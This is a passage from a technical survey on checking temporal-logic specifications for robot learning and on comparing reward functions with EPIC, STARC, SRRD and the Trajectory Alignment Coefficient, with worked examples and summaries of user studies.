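The paper presents these results as curves and in words, so the exact size of the fall is hard to state. The fall probably occurs because the partial specification only requires a policy to remember whether it has been to the right-hand target, while the full one also requires it to remember when it was there.

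The fifth environment, a robot arm called Fetch, shows how a partial specification can make a ranking of methods misleading. Someone who tested the methods there on the partial specification alone might have concluded that the choice of memory made little difference. With the third requirement added, the reward machines did even better than before, while the baselines generally got worse.

These results compare methods trained separately on each formula, so they don't show what happens when evaluators rescore the same finished policies after adding a requirement. A small example does show this. Suppose policy A moves to x = 4.5, waits there for 100 steps, then moves to −4.5 and stays. Policy B moves to 4, turns round at once, moves to −4 and returns to 0, and it is always within 30 steps of its next pass through 0.

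| | Robustness, partial | Robustness, full |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Policy B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A waits at 4.5, halfway between the edge of the target region and the safety limit, which gives it the highest score the partial specification allows. At that point it is 1.5 inside the target region and 2.5 outside the central region. The new requirement has the form "if P then Q", so its value is −1.5, the larger of −1.5 and −2.5. A satisfied the partial specification, and going back would not have raised its score under it.

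Omitting a requirement from a conjunction can never lower a trajectory's robustness, because robustness is the minimum over the joined requirements. A policy's satisfaction rate on the full formula therefore can't exceed its rate on the partial one. If policy A satisfies the partial formula in 95% of runs and policy B in 70%, A's rate on the full formula could be anywhere from 0 to 95%, and B's from 0 to 70%. A low rate on a partial formula thus shows that the policy often fails the task, provided that the formula's requirements belong to the task, but a high rate doesn't show that the policy usually succeeds.

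### Reading a formula is a poor way to check it

Many researchers describe formal specifications as easy for people to interpret, which suggests that a careful reader would notice a missing requirement. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, reviewed 25 papers that made this kind of claim and found that none had tested it on people. They then ran their own test with 62 adults, some from formal-methods research groups and others from the general public.

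The participants judged specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue player had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. Each participant saw 30 cases, each with a starting position and an STL specification for blue's path. For each case, they chose one of three answers: every path that satisfies the specification wins, some of these paths lose, or no path can satisfy it.

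On average, participants judged 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the specifications in the pool were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants also tended to make the more dangerous kind of error. They usually judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged most of those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped after finding one winning path instead of considering every path the formula allowed. Rewriting the formula in English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who had it were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

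Siu and colleagues acknowledge that the setting was artificial. An engineer who knows the robot and wrote the requirements might do much better than someone unfamiliar with the game. But most real robots need longer specifications than these.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve people's judgement by having them work through examples. In another grid game, participants could steer the agent and look for a path that satisfied the specification but lost the game. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between people who did this exercise, people who did it with feedback, and people who didn't do it. The rise from 45% to 65% doesn't show that the approach worked, because the game was different.

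### Why a written criterion still helps

These results undermine the claim that people can see what a formula allows by reading it, but unwritten criteria are no better. The observers of the ice-pouring robot disagreed even though they had no formula to misread. Hand-written rewards and success rates can leave out a requirement just as easily.

A formula at least fixes the criterion, so two laboratories that apply it to the same recordings, with the same rules for finite runs, get the same scores. Someone who objects to the result can point to a particular threshold or a missing requirement, whereas an objection to a human verdict often rests only on a different person's impression.

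A formula is also easy to correct. In the example with policies A and B, evaluators who discovered the missing requirement could add it and rescore every stored trajectory without running a robot again. This only works if the recordings contain the necessary signals, so evaluators have good reason to record more than the current formula uses. If people had judged the rollouts instead, they would have to watch them all again to apply a new criterion.

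### Checking a specification before using it

Some errors in a specification can be found without knowing the intended task. A set of requirements is *consistent* if at least one signal satisfies all of them, and *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) and *STLSat* (2026) present algorithms that check this. An inconsistent specification is easy to overlook in a comparison because it still ranks policies by their average scores, even though every rollout scores zero or less.

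*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* describes the central region as lying between −2 and 2, but its printed predicates require x to be both at least 2 and at most −2, which makes the full specification impossible to satisfy as printed. This is presumably a misprint, since the trained policies did satisfy the specification. A consistency check would catch this error, but it would not catch a missing requirement, because removing a requirement never makes a consistent set inconsistent.

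#### Test trajectories

People can also check a formula against examples. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) does this for program specifications. It splits a request into individual requirements, generates labelled test cases for each, and uses an automated prover to check whether the specification enforces the requirement in those cases. The tests focus on boundary values and cases designed to expose errors.

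The same idea would work for robots. Before the comparison, a team could write a dozen short trajectories, agree on which are acceptable, and check that the robustness of each has the right sign. In one, the robot should never move, which would expose vacuous satisfaction in the bowl formula. In another, it should reach the goal only at the last step, which would expose the collapse of "eventually always". People would judge one trajectory at a time, which is probably easier than judging everything a formula allows. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study, they found higher accuracy on single trajectories, though the participants in that study had studied logic and chose between only two answers.

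#### Translating the formula back

In Ye and Yin's method, a language model translates a requirement into STL, and a second step restates the formula in English without access to the original wording. The user compares the restatement with what they meant and either accepts it or explains what is wrong. This can repeat for up to ten rounds.

Ye and Yin tested seven language models on 500 requirements. The four strongest got between 81% and 89% right at the first attempt. With feedback, their reported accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%, but this is the share of formulas that an automated judge accepted. That share seems close to the true accuracy here, since experts confirmed 629 of 634 accepted formulas, but the gap can be much larger with a less accurate judge. When Ye and Yin made the judge wrongly accept 10% of incorrect formulas, one of the weaker models appeared to succeed on 92% of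 requirements, while its true accuracy fell from 76% to 62.5%.

Ye and Yin report that human users accepted a formula in 202 of 280 sessions, including 154 of the 160 sessions with the four strongest models. They do not report how often the users were right to accept it, which matters because the capture-the-flag participants approved bad specifications too readily.

Readers can also miss a problem when the restatement is accurate. "Eventually, the gripper is always within 0.2 of the goal" accurately translates the formula from the arm task, but most readers would approve it without noticing that only the last step counts. Back-translation is good for catching a wrong operator, number or unit, while test trajectories are better for finding unexpected consequences.

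#### Refining the formula automatically

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, revise specifications that are too hard for a learner to satisfy. In one test, a robot had to reach a goal region that included a blocked room it could not leave. Their program compared successful and failed runs, removed the blocked room from the goal region, and trained the policy again. The satisfaction rate rose from 15% to 85%.

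Every trajectory that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original, so the program can't make the task easier by dropping a requirement. It also can't loosen a requirement that was too strict. It may add restrictions, but it derives them from the learner's failures under the original formula, so it can't detect that people also wanted a smooth ride.

Refined specifications are useful for training but can be unfair for comparing policies. In another test, the program refined the specification to forbid a narrow passage because the learner often failed there, and the satisfaction rate rose from 30% to 75%. Another policy that used the passage safely would satisfy the original specification but fail the refined one. Evaluators should therefore score both policies on the original, unless the people who set the task agree that the passage should be forbidden.

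## Comparing the reward functions themselves

A policy's robustness is only indirect evidence about the reward function it was trained on, because robustness also depends on the learning algorithm, its settings and the length of training. A policy may do badly with a correct reward because the algorithm failed to optimise it, or do well with a reward that is wrong about behaviour the policy never tried. Several methods therefore compare reward functions directly, without training anything.

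### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a reward function's success depends on the learning algorithm. Its environment, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The learner can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true measure of success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the learner is not hungry.

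A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues allowed nine values for each number and removed the functions that plainly favour drinking all day, which left 5,196. They trained learners with different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms, and ranked the reward functions by the true measure in each setting. The rankings from different settings were largely uncorrelated. These rankings count success over all of training, so they measure both how fast a learner improves and how good it becomes.

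Booth and colleagues call a reward function *overfitted* to a setting if another function does worse in that setting but better across a wider range of settings. They asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its hyperparameters and a reward function for the same task. Of the experts, 68% overfitted their reward function to their other choices, and 53% wrote one whose optimal policy did not do the task.

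The experts typically scored each state separately, although a learner maximises the total reward. For example, suppose someone gives 1 for each step without hunger, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. The order of the states seems right, but if the food is six steps from the water, a learner gets more reward per step by staying hungry. If it stays beside the water, it gets 0.5 for about ten steps and then −1 for one thirsty step before it drinks again, an average of 0.36. If it reaches the food without becoming thirsty, it gets 3 on the way, about 10 while eating and −6 on the thirsty walk back, which is 7 in 22 steps, an average of 0.32.

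A comparison that uses one algorithm with one set of settings, like Li and colleagues' arm experiments, therefore shows which reward works better with that algorithm. Broader claims require testing more algorithms and settings, which takes many more training runs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, judged reward functions for Hungry Thirsty by training three algorithms with 18 combinations of settings and ten seeds each, a total of 540 training runs per reward function. That many runs is feasible on a tiny grid but not on a robot.

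### EPIC

*Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), the method of Gleave and colleagues, measures the distance between two reward functions in two steps.

1. Remove any potential-based shaping from both functions by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

   R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

   where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, each drawn independently from a fixed distribution.
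2. Compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2).

To see why the first step works, suppose a potential Φ has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward. The average reward for leaving s then contains −Φ(s), so subtracting that average cancels the −Φ(s) in the original reward. The average reward for leaving s′ contains −Φ(s′), so adding γ times that average cancels the γΦ(s′). The remaining terms are averages of Φ over all states, and they cancel each other.

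The first step also removes a constant bonus, and multiplying by a positive factor doesn't change the correlation, so the distance between r and 10r + 3 is 0. Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and exactly opposite ones have a distance of 1. Discarding the constant is right for the endless discounted tasks that the theory assumes. If the learner can leave a maze, the evaluator has to model the exit as a state that continues forever with a reward of 0, so that the bonus is no longer the same everywhere.

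Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the harm from optimising the wrong reward. If R_A is the true reward and R_B the learned one, the optimal policy for R_B loses at most

16 K ‖R_A‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ)

in return under R_A. Here ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the true rewards, and K measures how much more often the optimal policies use some transition than the coverage distribution does. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. On a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, that is 40,000. If every reward is 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ) anyway, so with this K the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.000003. Coverage that resembles the behaviour of the optimal policies gives a much smaller K, but finding those policies usually requires the training that EPIC is meant to avoid. Gleave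 and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions, and used rollouts of random actions in their own experiments.

EPIC also needs a second reward function to compare with, and the true one is usually unavailable outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned rewards by distance and putting more trust in large groups, since several methods produced similar results. This is reasonable if the methods used different data, but methods that all learned from the same flawed preferences may make the same mistake.

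### What STARC guarantees

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC can make a harmful difference look small. Suppose that R₁ is the true reward and R₂ the learned one, and that someone replaces policy π₁ with π₂ because π₂ has at least as high an expected return under R₂. If π₂ has a lower expected return under R₁, the loss is called *regret*. A distance d is *sound* for an environment if some constant U satisfies

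J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × d(R₁, R₂) × (max J₁ − min J₁)

for all such rewards and policies. J₁ is the expected return under R₁, and the last factor is the gap between the best and the worst policy. Soundness thus means that a small distance rules out losing a large share of what is at stake. Gleave and colleagues' bound covers only optimal policies and measures the loss in absolute units. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives no upper bound on regret of the stricter kind.

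A constructed example shows how this can happen. Let r be a reward for the moves a robot can make on a grid, and let h be a reward for impossible moves, such as jumping between opposite corners. Compare R₁ = r + h with R₂ = −r + h. No policy can collect h, so the best policy for R₂ is the worst for R₁. But EPIC includes h in the correlation if the coverage distribution contains impossible moves. If the adjusted h is uncorrelated with the adjusted r and has ten times its standard deviation, the correlation is 99/101 and the distance is 0.10. If it has a hundred times the standard deviation, the distance is 0.01. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds, because ‖R_A‖₂ grows with h, but we can no longer learn much about r from it.

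*Standardised Reward Comparison* (STARC) metrics avoid this by using the environment's transition probabilities. One version works as follows:

1. Choose any fixed policy, for instance one that acts at random, and compute V(s), its expected return from each state s.
2. Replace each reward by the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the next states S′ that action a can actually lead to.
3. Divide the resulting list of numbers by its length as a vector, so that multiplying the rewards by a positive factor makes no difference.
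4. Measure the distance between the two lists.

The number from step 2 is the *advantage* of an action, which is how much more the learner can expect from taking that action once and then following the fixed policy than from following the fixed policy from the start. The average excludes impossible moves, so h drops out. R₁ and R₂ then have exactly opposite advantages and are as far apart as two reward functions can be.

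Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC metrics are sound for finite environments, meaning that a small distance between two rewards guarantees low regret when one is optimised in place of the other. They also prove that a large distance means optimising one reward can cause high regret under the other. Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance can give such a lower bound in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the learner does, and rewards depend only on the state, all policies have the same expected return, so very different rewards cause no regret. The two results are consistent because STARC computes a separate distance for each environment. In this one every advantage is zero, so all such rewards have a distance of 0.

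A drawback of STARC distances is that each holds only for the environment it was computed for. If a robot moves from a dry floor to a wet one, its transition probabilities change and the distance has to be computed again. Gleave and colleagues kept EPIC independent of the transition probabilities so that it could also be informative about untested environments. An intermediate method, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) of Wulfe and colleagues (2022), removes shaping by averaging over the states that can actually follow, but it has no regret bound.

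### When most transitions are missing

Computing V requires evaluating a policy, which in a large environment means training a neural network. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, argue that this defeats the purpose, which is to avoid policy training. Skalse and colleagues report that STARC distances can follow worst-case regret much more closely than EPIC or DARD do, but Nyanhongo and colleagues describe the improvement in those same experiments as marginal.

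Their own concern is *transition sparsity*, which arises when the data contain only a small share of all transitions. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of a state and a next state, but a robot that can only step to a neighbouring cell produces fewer than 400 different transitions, however long it runs.

This interferes with EPIC's first step, which needs the average reward for going from each state to every other. If the averages include only the recorded transitions, a shaping potential Φ no longer cancels. It leaves behind

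γ(γΦ̄(s′) − Φ̄(s)),

apart from a constant, where Φ̄(x) is the average potential of the states recorded after x. If these were the same states for every x, this would be a constant too. On the grid, however, they are the neighbours of x. If Φ is minus the distance to a goal, the average over the neighbours is close to Φ(x) itself, so nearly all of the shaping survives. EPIC would then find a difference between a reward function and its own shaped version.

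Nyanhongo and colleagues propose the *Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance* (SRRD), which adds further averages to the first step to suit a wider variety of samples. They tested it in seven domains, including a grid, the strategy game StarCraft II and a database of hospital records. In one experiment, they inferred reward functions from the behaviour of different agents and used the distance to identify the agent each function came from. Under SRRD, rewards from the same agent were closer together, and rewards from different agents further apart, than under the earlier distances. This result supports using SRRD to group reward functions, but it doesn't show that SRRD can predict how much return a policy would lose.

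### Judging a reward by how it orders trajectories

EPIC, STARC and SRRD all compare one reward function with another. People who cannot write down a reward can often still say which of two trajectories is better. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* of Muslimani and colleagues measures how well the returns under a reward function reproduce such an ordering. It is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

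where the letters count pairs of trajectories:

- P is the number of pairs that the returns and the reference put in the same order.
- Q is the number of pairs that they put in opposite orders.
- X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the returns.
- Y₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reference.

Kendall's tau-b is a standard measure of agreement between rankings. It is 1 if the rankings match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The reference ranking can be incomplete, because the formula uses only the pairs that somebody has compared.

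The items in the ranking can also be gambles between trajectories. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, the return for a car is 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely nine times out of ten and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather leave the car parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs formed by the three trajectories and the gamble, and disagree on one, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. Without the gamble, the coefficient would be 1, because the reward function orders the three single trajectories correctly. Only the gamble shows that the penalty for a crash is too small. The return for a crash would have to be below −90 for parking to rank higher.

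Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does potential-based shaping if the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. Otherwise shaping can change which trajectory has the higher return. Suppose one trajectory starts two metres from the goal and returns 5, and another starts ten metres away and returns 3. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, shaping adds 2 to the first return and 10 to the second, making them 7 and 13.

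### Robustness as the reference

A formal specification can provide the reference order, since robustness ranks any set of trajectories. Here is a constructed case with four trajectories and two learned reward functions:

| Trajectory | Robustness | Return under reward 1 | Return under reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 50 | 70 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 70 | 40 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 20 | 50 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 20 | 20 |

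Reward 1 orders four of the six trajectory pairs the same way as robustness. It reverses the order of trajectories 1 and 2 and gives trajectories 3 and 4 the same return. So P = 4, Q = 1, X₀ = 1 and Y₀ = 0, and the coefficient is 3/√(6 × 5) = 0.55. Multiplying the returns by ten does not change the coefficient.

Reward 2 has the higher coefficient, 0.67, because it gets five pairs right and one wrong. But its wrong pair is trajectories 2 and 3, so it gives a higher return to a run that breaks the specification than to one that meets it. Reward 1's only wrong pair consists of two successful runs. The coefficient counts both errors equally, although most users would mind reward 2's error more.

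It therefore helps to report separately how many success-failure pairs each reward function orders correctly. Reward 1 orders all four pairs correctly and reward 2 orders three. Changing the unit of a predicate doesn't affect this count, although it can reorder trajectories 1 and 2, or 3 and 4.

Neither number covers behaviour that is missing from the set. Suppose reward 1 has a flaw that lets a robot collect a return of 500, with a robustness of −0.8, by spinning on the spot next to an obstacle. The coefficient stays at 0.55 unless the set includes such a run. Adding one creates four more wrong pairs and lowers the coefficient to −0.11. A learning algorithm searches for high returns, so it is likely to find this behaviour even if the evaluators didn't.

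Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing different kinds of trajectories, and generated theirs with partly trained agents that had learned from different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients based on 12 trajectories were highly correlated with those based on 1,200. Twelve may be too few for a robot, which can fail in more ways than an agent on Hungry Thirsty's 4 × 4 grid.

### Does the coefficient help people choose a reward?

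Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They could all see a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. In one condition they saw only the two reward functions besides this ranking, in another they also saw each function's coefficient, and in a third they saw a plot of the rankings as well. The reward function that produced better policies in the 540 training runs counted as the better one.

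| | Reward functions only | With coefficient | With coefficient and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better reward | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Mental workload, from 1 (low) to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |

Participants also took about half as long with the coefficient, but this difference was not significant after a correction for multiple tests, and the measurement excludes the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories. The study ranked them by the task's true measure of success instead of asking a human expert, so the ranking contained no human mistakes. The results show that people choose better with a summary of a correct ranking than without one, but the study didn't test how much a flawed ranking would mislead them.

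In a follow-up with a harder task, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners tune the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. This time a person, one of the researchers, had compared 148 pairs of video clips. Five participants saw only the returns of the trajectories in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient, which updated whenever they changed a weight. The researchers then trained policies on each participant's final reward and tested them in 125 episodes.

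Policies from the group with the coefficient landed on the pad in 63% of episodes on average, compared with 20% for the other group. The difference is statistically significant in a one-sided test, but results varied widely between participants. The second group's standard error was also 20 percentage points. Five participants would produce exactly this mean and standard error if one succeeded every time and the other four never did. The coefficient probably helps, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

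Tuning was still slow, with an average of 44 changes to the weights with the coefficient and 50 without it. The follow-up therefore also trains reward functions to maximise the coefficient. Counting correct pairs gives a learning algorithm no slope to follow, so Muslimani and colleagues replace the count with the average of

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 otherwise, and α sets how quickly the function levels off. They call this *Soft-TAC*. The usual loss for preference data keeps pulling hard on a pair that the reward gets badly wrong. Soft-TAC almost ignores such pairs, which helps if the person made a mistake but hurts if the person was right and the reward is wrong.

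In Lunar Lander, rewards trained with Soft-TAC led to successful landings in 70% of episodes, compared with 50% for the usual loss, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The results were clearer in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the preferences favoured shorter lap times. The average lap took 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC and 277.7 seconds with the usual loss. If a reward was trained to maximise the coefficient on some pairs of trajectories, a high coefficient on those pairs is not independent evidence, so evaluating the reward requires new pairs.

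### Five methods on three control tasks

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, used the coefficient to compare five methods that learn rewards from feedback. PEBBLE, SURF and QPA learn from preferences between pairs. RbRL and the paper's own method, R4, learn from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". RbRL pushes the returns of all trajectories with the same rating towards the middle of a fixed band. R4 repeatedly takes one trajectory from each rating class, ranks them by their predicted returns, and adjusts the reward to bring the ranks closer to the ratings.

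The simulated tasks were to make a two-legged walker walk, a cheetah-like robot run and a humanoid stand up. Each method trained a policy on its learned reward while receiving feedback simulated from the environment's own reward. The environment's reward was also the reference for the coefficient. The table shows the coefficients next to the policies' final returns under that reward.

| Method | Walker: coefficient | Walker: return | Cheetah: coefficient | Cheetah: return | Humanoid: coefficient | Humanoid: return |
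|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.47 | 246 | 0.88 | 464 | 0.35 | 30 |
| SURF | 0.54 | 367 | 0.84 | 496 | 0.16 | 5 |
| QPA | 0.65 | 627 | 0.81 | 502 | 0.15 | 6 |
| RbRL | 0.26 | 77 | 0.02 | 111 | −0.01 | 5 |
| R4 | 0.72 | 737 | 0.60 | 748 | 0.63 | 537 |

On the humanoid task, the coefficients range from −0.01 for RbRL, whose learned returns are practically unrelated to the true ones, to 0.63 for R4. Only R4 produced a policy with a substantial return. On the walker task, all five methods rank in the same order on both measures.

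The cheetah task is different. Leaving out RbRL, which is last on both measures, the other four methods come in exactly opposite orders. R4 has the lowest coefficient of the four and by far the highest return. (The returns of the other three are too close together, given their spread over five training runs, for their order to mean much.)

One likely reason is the choice of trajectories. Kharyal and colleagues computed the coefficients on trajectories from training. If they scored each method on its own trajectories, the test was easier for some methods than for others. A learner that improves slowly produces a wide range of bad and mediocre trajectories, which are easier to rank than the many similar trajectories of a learner that soon performs well. Scoring all five reward functions on one common set of trajectories would remove this problem.

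The coefficient also weights all pairs equally, but a policy that already runs well needs a reward that distinguishes good running from slightly better running. A reward can order hundreds of early failures perfectly and still give that policy no useful guidance. The returns don't measure reward quality alone either, because R4 also used a different feedback schedule and its own method of choosing trajectories to rate.

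Kharyal and colleagues also collected ratings from eight people, who often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns under the environment's reward. A reward learned from their ratings could represent their opinions well and still have a low coefficient against the environment's reward. When a reward is learned from human feedback, the reference should therefore come from the people who gave the feedback.

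### Demonstrations ranked by a formula

Robustness can also supply the ranking from which a reward is learned. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, Conference on Robot Learning, 2020) uses STL formulas to evaluate and rank demonstrations of varying quality, then derives a reward from those evaluations and rankings. Methods that learn from demonstrations often assume that the demonstrator is nearly perfect. A formula makes even a failed demonstration useful, because its low score marks behaviour to avoid.

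They tested the approach on grids and standard control tasks, and reported that it outperformed maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an established method that infers a reward from demonstrations without ranking them. This comparison has the difficulty that Booth and colleagues describe, because it is based on results, which depend on the learning algorithm as well as the reward.

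The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient would directly measure how closely the learned reward's ranking of trajectories matches their ranking by robustness, using trajectories that were not used to learn the reward. A high coefficient would mean that the learned reward has captured the formula's ordering beyond the demonstrations. It would be weak evidence that this reward is better than one learned from human preferences, because only this reward was fitted to the formula.

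### What each method needs

| Method | Needs | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training policies and rescoring them | A formula and many training runs | Whether the reward or the algorithm caused the result |
| EPIC | A reference reward and broad coverage of transitions | Opposite rewards that share a large irrelevant part |
| STARC | A reference reward, transition probabilities and the values of a fixed policy | Differences that matter only in another environment |
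| SRRD | A reference reward and a sample of transitions | Differences on transitions outside the sample |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | An ordering of trajectories with matched starting states | The size of differences, and behaviour outside the set |

When the reference is a temporal logic formula, the coefficient is the easiest direct method to apply. EPIC, STARC and SRRD need a reference that assigns a reward to every transition, but robustness scores a whole trajectory. For example, whether a step towards the green goal is good may depend on whether the robot has already visited the red one. Someone could add past visits to the state and write a reward that follows the formula, as reward machines do, but the distance would then be measured from that reward, not from the robustness.

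Evaluators can also combine the direct methods with policy training. They first compute the coefficient on a varied set of trajectories, discard the reward functions that order them badly, and train policies only on the rest. They then add rollouts of the trained policies to the set and recompute the coefficient. If it drops sharply, as it did for the spinning robot, training has produced behaviour that the reward function overvalues and that the first set did not contain.
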